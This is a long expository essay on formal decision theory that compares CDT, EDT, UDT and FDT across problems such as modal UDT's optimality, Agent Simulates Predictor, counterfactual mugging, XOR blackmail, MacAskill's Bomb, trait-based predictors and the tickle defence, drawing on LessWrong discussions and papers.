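But it would be strange to say that T has made a mistake. In f, a different action leads to the best outcome, and any other agent can rely on that. If T recommended a different action, though, b would also be different, so f would change and followers of T would still come second. A TDT agent that took both boxes would find box B empty, because the earlier simulation would have taken both too. Extensionality guarantees that f stays the same when one agent replaces another, but not necessarily when the theory written into the problem changes.

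### How well UDT can do

Modal UDT is a version of UDT for the provability model. It takes the outcomes in order, starting with the best:

- For each action in turn, it checks whether PA proves "if I take this action, the best outcome follows". It takes the first action for which there is a proof.
- If there is none, it does the same for the second-best outcome, and so on down the list.
- If no action provably leads to any outcome, it takes action 1.

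The agent would have to search forever to establish that no proof exists, so the model includes a halting oracle, an imaginary device that the agent can use to find out whether a search will ever end. The results therefore describe an ideal agent that no one could build.

Modal UDT, like every other theory, has an evil problem. But for every provably extensional problem, there is a true statement φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome available to any agent if it searches for proofs in PA + φ.

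To prove this, let φ be the list f itself, written out as "action 1 leads to f(1), action 2 leads to f(2)", and so on. Let j* be the best outcome on the list and i* the first action that leads to it. With φ as an axiom and the problem provably extensional, there is a proof that taking i* leads to j*, so the search ends there at the latest. Suppose it ends earlier, at a proof that some action i leads to some outcome j. The agent then takes action i. The axioms are true, so the implication is true, and since the agent has made its "if" part true, j really does follow. But j cannot be better than j*, the best outcome on the list. It also cannot be j* itself, because i would then be an action earlier than i* that leads to j*. The agent therefore takes i* and gets j*.

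This result is less impressive than it sounds, because φ gives the agent a correct list of outcomes. It shows that modal UDT makes good use of the list, which is not trivial given how misleading implications can be, but it doesn't show that the agent could have worked out the list. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* contains a more useful version. If modal UDT's axioms can prove what a rival theory does on a provably extensional problem and which outcome the rival gets, then modal UDT does at least as well as the rival on that problem. The agent doesn't need to know the rest of the list.

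It doesn't need an axiom tailored to each problem either. Consider the series "PA is consistent", "PA does not prove its own inconsistency", "PA does not prove that it proves its own inconsistency", and so on. Each statement is stronger than the one before. Every formula in the model that describes a particular agent in a particular problem can be proved or disproved by adding a statement from far enough along the series. According to a note under the post, this theorem comes from the logician George Boolos, and the optimality result should also hold for agents that use Slepnev's rule of taking any action they prove they won't take.

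The evil problem for modal UDT with two actions shows how the extra axioms help. It gives the best outcome only to an agent that acts differently from the plain version of modal UDT, which uses only PA. The plain version cannot prove that either action leads to the best outcome. For example, a proof that action 1 does so would also prove that the plain version doesn't take action 1, but the plain version would then take it. It therefore accepts the second-best outcome and takes action 1. PA cannot prove that this happens unless we add the axiom that PA does not prove its own inconsistency. A modal UDT agent with that axiom proves that the plain version takes action 1, so it takes action 2 and gets the best outcome. This stronger agent has an evil problem of its own, which an agent with a still stronger axiom can solve. Every provably extensional problem is solved by some version of UDT, but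 no version solves them all.

### Does the rival only think longer?

A defender of UDT could say that the evil problems test computing power rather than wisdom. A CDT agent that beats a UDT agent has to work out what the UDT agent will do and then do something else, so it must think for longer. Even a UDT agent with ten years to think might lose to a CDT agent with eleven. If someone told the UDT agent what the CDT agent was going to do, it could do just as well.

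This works if the simulated agent has not been told that the CDT agent takes both boxes. But suppose the predictor fills box B if and only if a UDT agent would take one box after being told this. If the UDT agent has been told and takes both boxes, so does the simulation, and box B is empty. So the UDT agent still takes one box, while the CDT agent takes both and leaves with $1,000 more.

One commenter on *Problematic Problems for TDT* instead attributed the difference to missing information. Everyone except the TDT agent can infer that they are not in the simulation, and the TDT agent can't because of what it is, not because of anything it chooses. Suppose the predictor simulates TDT and reveals the code she simulated to "TDT-prime", which is TDT with an extra comment in its source code. TDT-prime can see that the code is not its own, take both boxes and get $1,001,000. But a predictor can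 simulate TDT-prime instead, and variants that treat each other as unrelated may lose the benefits of cooperating.

In another version from the same discussion, the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent, so the problem doesn't single out either theory. The simulated CDT agent takes both boxes and the simulated TDT agent takes one, so box B is full half the time. A real TDT agent gets $500,000 on average and a real CDT agent gets $501,000. Yet if TDT recommended taking both boxes, its followers would get only $1,000. The CDT agent does better because it benefits from the simulated TDT agent's choice to take one box, while the TDT agent loses out when the predictor simulates a CDT agent. An agent can therefore get as much as its theory could possibly get it and still get less than an agent that follows a different theory.

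Randomising solves only the simplest evil problem, in which there are two actions and an agent wins by choosing a different action from a simulated agent. If the simulated agent decides by an unpredictable toss of a fair coin, everyone has an even chance of winning, so no rival does better. In drnickbone's second problem, however, there are ten boxes and the agent may take one. The predictor calculates how likely a TDT agent is to take each box and puts $1,000,000 in the least likely one, choosing the lowest number if there is a tie. At least one box must have a probability of 10% or less, so a TDT agent can do no better than take each box with a probability of 10%. The money is then in box 1. The TDT agent expects $100,000, while a CDT agent that has worked this out takes box 1 and gets the million every time. With a thousand boxes, the TDT agent expects only $1,000.

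The ten-box problem is still extensional, but it depends on an abrupt change in where the money is placed. If the TDT agent became even slightly less likely to take box 7 than any other box, the whole million would move from box 1 to box 7. A predictor whose estimates had small errors could not reliably find the least likely box when the probabilities are nearly equal. That would be a reason to take this example less seriously, but it would not affect the evil problems for agents that don't randomise.

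### When the universe has to prove what the agent will do

All of these results assume that the universe runs the agent to determine what it does. A different difficulty arises when the outcome depends on what can be proved about the agent, just as the agent's action depends on what it can prove about the universe. Consider two universes in which the agent can go left or right. In the first, the outcome is good if and only if PA proves that the agent goes left, and in the second, if and only if PA proves that it goes right. An agent that always goes left gets the good outcome in the first universe, and one that always goes right gets it in the second. But no agent in the provability model can get the good outcome in both, even though it knows which universe it is in.

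If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so every statement that starts with □ would be true. The agent's action depends on the universe only through such statements, so the agent would do the same thing in both universes. PA can prove that its inconsistency would imply this. Now suppose that the agent gets the good outcome in both universes. Then PA proves that the agent goes left in one and right in the other. Combining the two results, PA proves its own consistency. A consistent PA cannot do this, by Gödel's theorem, so the agent gets the bad outcome in at least one universe.

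The agent may still go left in the first universe and right in the second. In at least one of them, it then takes the same action as a fixed-action agent but gets a worse outcome, because PA cannot prove what the agent will do. The problem is no longer extensional, even though the universe isn't set up to favor any way of thinking.

A predictor with stronger axioms can avoid this obstacle. If she reasons from PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, her proving that the agent's actions differ no longer leads to a contradiction. According to a comment under *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT*, an agent can then win in both universes by doing one thing if its own search for a proof succeeds and another if it fails. More actions seem to require still stronger axioms, and as the post's title indicates, adding a hundred such axioms is not always enough to predict modal UDT.

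### Agent Simulates Predictor

Gary Drescher devised a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, in which Newcomb's predictor has much less computing power than the agent. The agent can simulate her and learn her forecast. Once it knows the forecast, the contents of box B are settled, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever they are. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but she can follow this short argument. She therefore forecasts that it will take both boxes and leaves box B empty, so the agent gets $1,000. A program that always takes only box B, and is too simple to simulate anything, gets $1 million.

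*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* compares two formal versions of Newcomb's problem. In each, the predictor searches for a proof of what the agent will do, and fills box B only if she proves that the agent will take one box. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing, and takes the first action for which it finds a proof. Either the predictor or the agent reasons from PA, with no limit on the length of proofs. The other uses the much stronger axioms of set theory (ZFC), but considers only proofs up to a fixed length. ZFC proves that everything PA proves is true.

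If the agent uses ZFC and the predictor uses PA, the agent takes one box. The agent can prove that any forecast the predictor proves will be correct. It can also prove that the predictor will find a proof of whatever the agent does, because the agent's search is finite and can be traced step by step in PA. The agent therefore proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and acts on that proof, and the predictor fills the box.

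If they exchange axioms, the agent takes both boxes. The predictor's search is now the finite one, so the agent can trace it in PA and learn what she forecasts. If she forecasts one-boxing, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and takes both. If she doesn't, it proves that taking both yields $1,000, finds no proof of anything better, and again takes both. The predictor can prove all of this in ZFC, so she correctly forecasts that the agent will take both boxes and leaves box B empty.

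The agent's mistake, if it makes one, is hard to identify. PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent has no guarantee that the predictor's proofs are reliable. A commenter on the post suggests that taking both boxes might therefore be right, but finds it worrying that the agent proves that one-boxing yields nothing rather than that it yields $1,000,000. The agent has learned that the box is empty and treats that as fixed, although the box is empty only because of how the agent reasons.

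Two agents with the same policy can also fare differently against this predictor. Suppose one has the single instruction "take one box", while the other takes one box after a calculation so long that no proof of the result fits within the predictor's limit. The predictor proves that the first will take one box, so she fills its box and it gets $1,000,000. She can't prove what the second will do, so she follows her rule and leaves its box empty, and it gets nothing. Clara and Henry, who both took one box but were not equally easy to forecast, differed in the same way.

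Chris Leong began a LessWrong discussion, *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem*, about whether this makes the problem unfair. He points out that the predictor can forecast an agent only if the agent's algorithm is simple enough, so the outcome depends on the algorithm as well as the decision. He considers a problem fair if it belongs to a class in which a single algorithm could do as well as possible on every problem. Slepnev agrees that this problem doesn't seem fair. It fits none of the three essentially equivalent classes of fair problems he had defined for UDT, and he had found no such class for ordinary programs without a halting oracle.

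Wei Dai, who proposed the first version of UDT, replies that a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real one. He thinks this one captures part of bargaining. Two players, a human and a UDT agent that can simulate her completely, each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars; otherwise both get nothing. The human expects the agent to foresee her choice, so she writes 9. The agent does foresee it and can do no better than write 1, so it gets $1 and she gets $9, even though it is the better predictor. Leong answers that other people sometimes have reason to exploit or attack a player who is too capable, and that this is unfair but part of life.

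Leong and Dai are partly using the word "fair" for different things. Leong is right by the swap test, since the problem is not extensional. But Dai's example shows that the restriction excludes common situations, because people often have to forecast others at least as clever as themselves. Dai also argues that we need not give up on such problems, because if one theory does well on them and another does well elsewhere, a third could recognise the type of problem and apply whichever theory suits it. The universes that reward provable left turns and provable right turns show that this doesn't follow. Always going left works in one and always going right works in the other, but an agent that chooses between these rules is harder to predict than either rule, and it cannot win in both. A theory that handles both kinds of problem may still exist, but it would have to be simple enough for the weaker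 predictor to predict.

Another participant suggests repeating the problem many times, with a predictor that learns from earlier rounds. If the agent always takes one box, the predictor will eventually expect this, even if the agent's reasoning is far too long for her to trace, so in the long run only the agent's policy matters. In a single round, the predictor has no earlier rounds to learn from, and an agent that takes one box after a long calculation still gets nothing.

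## Predictions about situations that never arise

A predictor that learns from earlier rounds can learn only about situations that came up in them. But several well-known predictors in decision theory, called counterfactual predictors, act on what the agent would have done in a situation that may never come up. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker is one, since she may leave a passenger in the desert because of what he would have done in the city. Newcomb's predictor is not counterfactual, because she forecasts a choice that the agent will make, and the agent cannot see into the closed boxes beforehand.

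### Is there anything to forecast?

A deterministic program has an answer for every input on which it halts, whether or not it ever receives that input. To find out what it would do on seeing a full box, one can show a copy of it a camera image of one. This works even when the situation is impossible. Suppose a perfect predictor uses glass boxes, and a program would take both on seeing box B full. The program will never see box B full, but a copy still responds to the image. But if the program reasons from the rules, it may conclude that the image can't be genuine, and its answer will depend on how it handles the contradiction.

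There may be no settled answer about what a person would have done in a situation that never arose. Whether Henry would have paid a stranger $10 last Tuesday could depend on whether he had slept, how the stranger asked, or some chance event in his brain. A policy can include probabilities, so "he would have paid with probability 0.7" is an acceptable answer if chance is the only difficulty. But if he would have paid when rested and refused when tired, there is no single probability until somebody specifies how tired he is. A thought experiment can specify this, but an actual predictor has to choose some version of the situation, and two good predictors might choose differently.

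Checking the forecasts is a separate problem. Imagine 1,000 people facing glass boxes, of whom 500 would take only box B if they saw it full. A cautious predictor fills the box for the ten she is surest of, and all ten take only box B. Her visible record is perfect, but she has wrongly classed 490 people as two-boxers. Nobody will find out, because those people never see a full box. The remedy is to fill some boxes at random, whatever the forecast, and see what people take. A driver could test her judgement in the same way by occasionally rescuing passengers she distrusts, though she would lose some fares.

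### Counterfactual mugging

Omega is the usual name for an honest and nearly infallible predictor. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009), Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $10, and on heads it gives her $100 if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. (Nesov's own sums were $100 and $10,000.) The agent learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails, she will never meet Omega again, and paying has no other effect.

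Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. UDT therefore says to pay. CDT says to refuse, because the payment causes nothing good, and so does EDT, because an agent who already knows that the coin landed tails would learn nothing good from her own payment. Omega doesn't have to be especially accurate. If it is right with probability p about payers and refusers alike, paying is worth 50p − 5 and refusing 50(1 − p), so paying is the better policy when p is above 0.55.

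LessWrong's reference entry *Counterfactual Mugging* distinguishes this case from Newcomb's problem and the hitchhiker by who benefits. A hitchhiker who pays is alive because she is the kind of person who pays. An agent who pays Omega is $10 poorer, and all the benefit goes to a version of her who saw heads. Nesov makes this starker by supposing that the coin is deterministic and was always going to land tails. The $45 expected gain is then an average over outcomes that the agent once couldn't rule out. According to LessWrong, people generally agree that an agent who can commit in advance to paying should do so, but disagree about an agent who never had the chance.

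A commenter under Nesov's post introduced a rival, No-mega, who rewards people who would refuse Omega. Suppose No-mega's reward is also $100, and let n be the prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega. Paying Omega is worth 45(1 − n) and refusing is worth 100n, so refusing is the better policy when n exceeds 9/29, or about 31%. An agent who follows UDT cannot dismiss No-mega just because she met Omega, since No-mega pays in the cases where she meets it instead. She needs a prior estimate of how common each kind of predictor is, and there is no record of either to base it on.

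### The termite letter

In a problem called XOR blackmail, a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost its owner $10,000. Omega inspects the house and forecasts whether the owner would send $100 in reply to a letter. It sends the letter only if exactly one of two things is true, that the house has termites or that the owner will pay, and the letter explains this. ("XOR" is the logician's "exclusive or".)

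| Owner's policy | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | letter comes, loses $100 | no letter, loses $10,000 | $199 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | no letter, loses nothing | letter comes, loses $10,000 | $100 |

An owner who follows plain EDT pays, because once the letter has arrived, paying would be evidence that the house has no termites and refusing would be evidence of a $10,000 bill. An owner who refuses is just as likely to have termites, but gets fewer letters and saves $99 on average. CDT recommends refusing because the payment can't remove termites, and UDT recommends it because a policy of refusing costs less on average, as the last column shows.

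Refusing is the better policy however badly Omega predicts payment, because the letter never affects the termites. Omega's accuracy affects only whether EDT wrongly recommends paying. If Omega is equally accurate about payers and refusers, an accuracy of about 62% is enough for an EDT agent to pay.

### When the agent can see the forecast

The termite letter partly reveals what Omega has predicted. In transparent Newcomb, a version of Newcomb's problem with glass boxes, the agent can see the forecast before choosing. Any predictor who reveals her forecast this way has to consider counterfactuals. Suppose she wants to leave a note saying what she expects. If she writes it before forecasting, it carries no information. If she forecasts first, she has to ask what the agent would do on reading a particular note, and she may then decide not to leave that note.

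Seeing the forecast can also cost an agent money. An EDT agent expects so much less from glass boxes than from closed ones that, at 99% accuracy, she would pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold, provided the predictor knew she would wear it. An FDT agent would pay nothing for one. This is a good argument against EDT, but it doesn't help to decide between FDT and CDT, because a CDT agent takes both boxes whether they are glass or closed, so she wouldn't pay for a blindfold either.

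Once the agent sees two full boxes, she knows how much money each choice will bring, yet under FDT she should take the smaller sum. Many people can accept that when she gives up only $1,000 and still leaves rich.

### Bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) describes a case with higher stakes. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death if she takes it. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left-hand box if and only if she predicted that the agent would take the right-hand one. She left a note telling the agent that she had predicted the right-hand box. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict her again.

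CDT and EDT recommend that she pay the $100, while FDT recommends that she take the box with the bomb. FDT's reasoning is that if her procedure's output were "left", the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and put no bomb in the box.

MacAskill's case is incomplete because he doesn't say what the simulated agent saw. A commenter points out that if she saw an empty left-hand box, she would have taken it, so a bomb would mean that this was the predictor's one mistake. The prediction would not have depended on what the real agent does on seeing the bomb, so she should go right under UDT too. The theories give different recommendations only if the prediction concerned what she would do on seeing a bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) restates the problem in this form, and the rest of the discussion assumes it.

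Let D be the loss from dying, in dollars. The two policies then cost, on average,

- left: 10^(−24) × D
- right: almost exactly $100

Left is the cheaper policy unless D, the cost of death, exceeds 10^26 dollars. If D is $1,000,000, as in the hitchhiker problem, the expected cost of the risk is 10^(−18) dollars. People routinely accept far greater risks of death for less than $100, such as when they drive across town to save money on a sofa.

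MacAskill objects that none of this matters to somebody looking at a bomb. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act would yield should choose the act that yields most. He considers this one of the most basic requirements on any decision theory. An agent facing Bomb knows that left means death and right means losing $100, so probabilities are no longer relevant.

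Defenders of FDT reply that appealing to Guaranteed Payoffs assumes what is in dispute. The principle also forbids a hitchhiker to pay a driver whose predictions are perfectly accurate once she is safe, and it forbids leaving $1,000 in a glass box. One commenter adds a bet in which a predictor offers two-to-one odds on a fair coin, but pays out only to people she predicts would pay her if they lost. Someone who would pay after losing gains an average of 50 cents per dollar staked, while someone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs would refuse to pay after losing and so can never collect any winnings.

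Abram Demski, who had also commented on MacAskill's draft, argues that we should judge a policy by its expected value under the probabilities that define the problem. In Bomb, an agent who would go left has only one chance in a trillion trillion of meeting the bomb. He thinks objecting that she burns is like a gambler complaining about good odds after an unlucky throw. Another commenter compares it to calling airline passengers fools because their plane crashed. MacAskill replies that someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus, should obviously choose hummus, whatever her prior probabilities were. Demski responds, rightly it seems, that the best policy by her prior is to take whichever she turns out to like, which already means choosing hummus.

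The comparisons with the gambler and the passengers are weaker than they look, because a gambler can't take back a throw and a passenger can't get off a falling plane, but the agent facing Bomb can still avoid the bomb by paying $100. A defender of FDT will say, correctly, that if she pays, she was never the sort of agent who goes left, so it's no surprise that she found a bomb. But this fact about herself doesn't give her a reason to prefer burning now.

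Some defenders suggest that the agent has a reason to go left because she may be the simulation. If the predictor ran a copy that also saw a bomb, she can't tell whether she is the copy or the real agent, and by going left as the copy she would save the real agent $100. This gives her a reason only if she cares about the real agent. If she cares only about whichever one she is, she goes right, because her choice might kill her if she is real and makes no difference to her if she is the copy, since the simulation ends. The suggestion also fails if the predictor reached the same forecast without running anything conscious, because the agent could then be sure that she is real.

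*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* suggests that FDT's verdicts can be read as claims about what an agent would have wanted to commit herself to, rather than about which act is rational. She can make one general commitment now to act accordingly in future. This removes much of the strangeness, since most people accept that a person might do something terrible to keep a commitment. But it doesn't cover an agent who never made one. A commenter on MacAskill's critique imagines such an agent saying that, because she made no commitment and cares only about herself, it is rational for her to go right. The commenter admits to having no answer.

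The dispute also depends heavily on the error rate. If death is counted as a loss of $1,000,000, going left and going right break even when the predictor errs about once in 10,000 cases. At one error in 1,000, going left costs $1,000 on average and going right just under $100, so going right is the better choice under every theory discussed here. Going right is also the better policy if there is more than about one chance in 10,000 that the story is wrong and the predictor plants bombs regardless of her forecast.

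### Giving the predictor a motive

A recent defence of FDT holds that a counterfactual predictor is really another player in a game. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money and another accepts or rejects the split. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. Proposers learn to make decent offers because they expect people to reject greedy ones. Prudent proposers are therefore acting on a forecast of behaviour they will never observe. It is easy to see why a responder might want to be known for rejecting bad offers, even though each rejection costs her money.

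Bomb then becomes a case of ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. An extortionist can attack a company or leave it alone. If she attacks, the company can pay $100 and recover its data, or refuse and suffer a large loss. Attacking a company that refuses wastes her effort and may bring in the police, so she first predicts the response and attacks only if she expects payment. Paying corresponds to going right, and refusing to going left. She almost never attacks a company that would refuse. If she misjudges such a company and attacks, it loses its data, but on this view refusing is still a good policy.

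If the company takes the extortionist's rule as given, her motive changes nothing, because the same policies lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. It is also easy to invent a motive for any rule. For example, somebody who pays only followers of EDT could be a player who enjoys spending time with them. Since any predictor can be redescribed as a player with goals, doing so does not make her more realistic.

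Giving the predictor a believable motive affects what accuracy is believable. Suppose an attack costs the extortionist $20 and the ransom is $100. She will attack any company that she thinks has more than a 20% chance of paying, and she has no reason to spend a lot on better forecasts. If she is wrong 5% of the time, a company that would refuse loses its data 5% of the time, while one that would pay loses $95 on average. Refusing is the better policy if the data are worth less than $1,900. If they are worth $100,000, refusing costs $5,000 on average and the company should be ready to pay. The verdict in Bomb, where the loss is many thousands of times the ransom, depends on an accuracy that no extortionist would pay for.

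The extortionist's motive also means that her rule can change. If most companies refused, extortion would stop being profitable, and even those willing to pay would be safer. If she could visibly bind herself to attack regardless of her forecasts, refusing would no longer protect anybody. Bomb's predictor, by contrast, is dead and cannot adapt. A real company that refuses may also deter the next attacker, which is a causal benefit that CDT can count. This benefit probably explains some of the appeal of refusing in the ransomware story, and MacAskill deliberately removed it by making his agent the last person alive.

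Game theory does not settle the matter in FDT's favour either. The usual way to solve such a game is to start from the last move. Once the attack has happened, paying $100 is better than losing the data, so the company will pay, and the extortionist, foreseeing this, attacks. There is another equilibrium, in which the company would refuse to pay and the extortionist stays away. Neither side would gain by changing its plan alone, but the usual method rejects this equilibrium because the refusal is not credible. Demski says that UDT, in one-player games, drops this requirement that every part of a plan be best when its turn comes. A correspondent in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a post by MIRI, the institute that developed FDT, guesses that game theorists would reach the right answers once somebody specified these problems fully. Perhaps they would, but they would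 first have to decide whether a plan must still make sense when the time comes to carry it out, which is the point on which MacAskill and Demski disagree.

### Which of these predictors could exist

The predictor in Bomb has no plausible real-world counterpart. After n correct forecasts in a row, we can be 95% confident that a predictor's error rate is at most about 3/n. Establishing her error rate of one in a trillion trillion this way would therefore take about three trillion trillion correct forecasts, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Someone might instead trust her because they understood her method, but ordinary computers malfunction more often than she errs.

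The termite letter is partly plausible, since swindlers have good reason to write to people who are likely to pay. But it works on an EDT agent only if she trusts the sender to follow an odd rule, which includes writing to some owners who are sure to refuse.

It is hard to see why Omega would offer its coin flip, since it gives away $45 on average to everyone who would pay. Some cases between people are closer to real life. One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagines a lottery company selling its last two tickets, one of which will win $10,000, for $100 each. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks for his $100. Most people would pay him, but as other commenters note, they have to keep living next door to him, and it isn't part of the story that he would have kept a winning ticket from somebody unwilling to repay him. In *"Counterfactual mugging"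 a.k.a. "charity"* (2018), a poor man tells a rich man that, if their fortunes had been reversed, he would have given him money if and only if he predicted that the rich man would do the same for him. The post acknowledges that it is doubtful whether the poor man can predict this.

Secrets provide a better counterpart. According to LessWrong's entry, the researcher Scott Garrabrant prefers a version of the problem in which the agent brings it on herself by withholding information. In a simple game of this kind, a player draws a high or a low card with equal probability and may show it. Her opponent then states a probability p that the card is high, and she loses p² dollars. If she shows low cards and hides high ones, the opponent knows that a hidden card is high, and she loses $1 half the time, or 50 cents on average. If she always hides her card, he says one half and she loses 25 cents every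 time. When her card is low, hiding it costs her 25 cents she could have saved by showing it, but she hides it so that she would lose less if the card were high. An innocent suspect makes the same sort of sacrifice when she declines to answer questions so that silence won't give her away if she is ever guilty.

The opponent in this game needs to know only whether the player usually shows low cards, which he can learn by watching her play or from what most players do. The extortionist can likewise look at how a company has acted in the past and how similar companies act. Like Omega, both respond to what someone would do in a situation that may not arise, but they estimate this from past behavior.

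## Predicting by simulation and predicting by traits

An estimate from past behaviour can be as accurate as a full simulation of the agent, and so can an estimate from a feature that plays no part in her reasoning. Suppose that four predictors offer Newcomb's two boxes, and that each is right 75% of the time, both about people who take one box and about people who take two:

- A simulator runs a copy of the agent's decision procedure, but her equipment is unreliable.
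- A judge of character talks to the agent for an hour and forms an impression.
- A passport officer looks only at nationality. Half of the players are Scottish and half are English. Three quarters of the Scots take one box and three quarters of the English take both, so she fills box B for every Scot and for nobody else.
- A geneticist looks only for a gene that half of the players carry. Three quarters of the carriers take both boxes and three quarters of the others take one, so she fills box B for everyone without the gene.

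The passport officer and the geneticist use trait-based prediction. They forecast from a feature that is correlated with a choice, without modelling how the agent decides. In all four cases, people who take one box average $750,000 and people who take both average $251,000, but the theories still give different advice about different predictors.

| Predictor | CDT | Plain EDT | FDT and UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
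| Simulator | both boxes, unless the agent thinks she may be the simulation | one box | one box |
| Judge of character | both boxes | one box | one box, if the judge's impression depends enough on what the agent will choose |
| Passport officer | both boxes | both boxes if she knows her nationality, otherwise one | both boxes |
| Geneticist | both boxes | one box, if she doesn't know whether she has the gene | both boxes |

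Under CDT, the prediction method makes no difference, because the contents of box B are settled by the time the agent chooses. Under EDT, the method matters only through what the agent already knows. If the forecast is based on nationality, an Englishwoman who knows where she was born also knows that box B is empty. As a commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* points out, no English player ever leaves with the million, so one-boxing would just cost her $1,000. Under FDT, the agent asks whether the forecast would differ if her decision procedure had a different output. It would if the forecast came from a working simulation of her, but not if it came from her nationality or genes, which her decision can't change.

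The passport officer and the geneticist also fail the swap test. If an English player replaces a Scottish one who has the same policy, box B goes from full to empty. The simulator passes, as long as her equipment fails equally often for everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares use their smoking lesion problem to describe another way to tell these cases apart. The payoffs match Newcomb's problem, since smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding a fatal cancer is worth $1,000,000. Suppose a CDT agent is offered two binding commitments, one to take a single box, made before the forecast, and one not to smoke, made before the cancer spreads. She would readily accept the first and decline the second, because only the first improves her chance of the larger payoff. She would likewise commit to one box before the simulator switched on her machine, and perhaps before the judge's interview, but not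 before handing over her passport. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, add that if the predictor reads the agent's DNA at birth, CDT recommends two-boxing even as an advance plan, however early in her life she makes it. For CDT to recommend one-boxing, she would have to imagine choosing her own genes before she was born.

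### Knowing one's own inclination

Plain EDT gives the geneticist power over people who have nothing to gain by pleasing her. The tickle defence, developed by the philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Ellery Eells, tries to avoid this problem. A gene would most obviously influence a choice through a desire, which is the "tickle" in the name. An agent who can feel this desire already has the evidence about her genes that her choice would have given her.

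Suppose the geneticist's gene works only by giving people an urge to take everything on the table. The urge affects 210 of 240 carriers and 30 of 240 non-carriers. Five sixths of the people with the urge take both boxes, compared with one sixth of the people without it.

| | Carriers (box B empty) | Non-carriers (box B full) | Share with box B full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urge, takes both | 175 | 25 | 12.5% |
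| Urge, takes one | 35 | 5 | 12.5% |
| No urge, takes both | 5 | 35 | 87.5% |
| No urge, takes one | 25 | 175 | 87.5% |

Among all 480 people, box B is full for 75% of those who take one box and 25% of those who take both, so the geneticist is as accurate as usual. But an agent who feels the urge has a 12.5% chance of a full box whether she takes one box or both, and an agent who doesn't feel it has an 87.5% chance either way. In both cases, EDT now recommends taking both boxes, because that adds $1,000.

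The defence works only if people can notice the desire and the gene affects their choice only through it. If the gene also affects how people act on the desire, a carrier's choice is still evidence about whether she has the gene, even once she has noticed the desire. This must be the case when the gene predicts the choice perfectly but the desire doesn't, because she can then infer from her choice whether she has the gene, whatever she felt beforehand. Fallenstein thinks the smoking lesion is a poor argument against EDT for AI systems, because such a system would know its own utility function and so would already know whether it valued smoking.

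Knowing her inclination doesn't help the agent as much against the simulator. If she feels the urge and resists it, a working simulation resists it too, so her choice is still evidence about what is in the box even after she accounts for the urge. It would stop being evidence only if she already knew what she was going to choose. On some versions of the defence, careful deliberation gets her close to knowing this, so those versions lead to two-boxing in the ordinary Newcomb's problem as well. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger studies models of deliberation as a process over time. Critics had used such models to argue that the defence fails because introspection does not break the link between the act and the state of the world. Huttegger argues that introspection does break this link on an adequate account of rational deliberation, though he describes his proposal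 as modest.

If he is right, EDT and CDT agree, and the method of prediction no longer matters to either. If the defence works only for desires that an agent can feel before she has decided, EDT recommends taking one box against the simulator and both against the geneticist, just as FDT does. Some agents, such as Slepnev's proof-searching agent, can't use the stronger version of the defence, because they can never prove in advance what they will do and so don't know their choice until they act.

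### An agent who may be the simulation

A causal decision theorist can also end up taking one box from the simulator. An accurate simulation of the agent sees two boxes and goes through the same thoughts, so the agent may be unable to tell whether she is the real person or the copy (some agents could tell, but suppose that she can't). If she is the copy, her choice causes the predictor to fill box B or leave it empty. Let s be her probability of being the copy. By one-boxing instead of two-boxing she causes a gain of

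s × 1,000,000 − (1 − s) × 1,000

which is $499,500 when s is one half, and positive whenever s is above 1 in 1,001. As with the simulated agent in Bomb, this works only if the copy cares what the real agent receives.

Cooper and colleagues examine how far the argument extends. They start with a predictor who tosses a fair coin. On tails, she simulates the agent and acts on the result, so she is always right. On heads, she fills box B or leaves it empty at random, so she is right half the time. Her overall accuracy is 75%. The agent now has to assign a probability to being the simulated copy, and philosophers disagree about how. "Halfers" keep the probability of tails at one half and divide it equally between the copy and the real agent, so the chance of being the copy is one quarter. "Thirders" assign a probability of one third to each of the people the agent might be: a real agent after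 heads, a real agent after tails, and a copy after tails.

Both answers are far above 1 in 1,001, but the difference between them can change the decision when the sure prize is larger. If box A contains $400,000, then before the coin toss a policy of one-boxing is worth $750,000 and a policy of two-boxing is worth $650,000. A thirder who follows CDT compares 1/3 × $1,000,000 with 2/3 × $400,000 and takes one box. A halfer compares 1/4 × $1,000,000 with 3/4 × $400,000 and takes both. So an agent who follows CDT acts on the best policy if she assigns probabilities as thirders do.

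In the general case, a function F describes how something in the world depends on the agent's policy. If she cooperates or one-boxes with probability p, the other party cooperates or predicts one-boxing with probability F(p). When F is a polynomial of a suitable kind, the agent can regard the other party as running a fixed number of simulations of her and combining the results. When F is only continuous, such models can approximate it as closely as one likes by using more simulations. When F is differentiable, meaning it has a definite slope everywhere, CDT permits the best policy if the agent holds suitable beliefs about who she might be.

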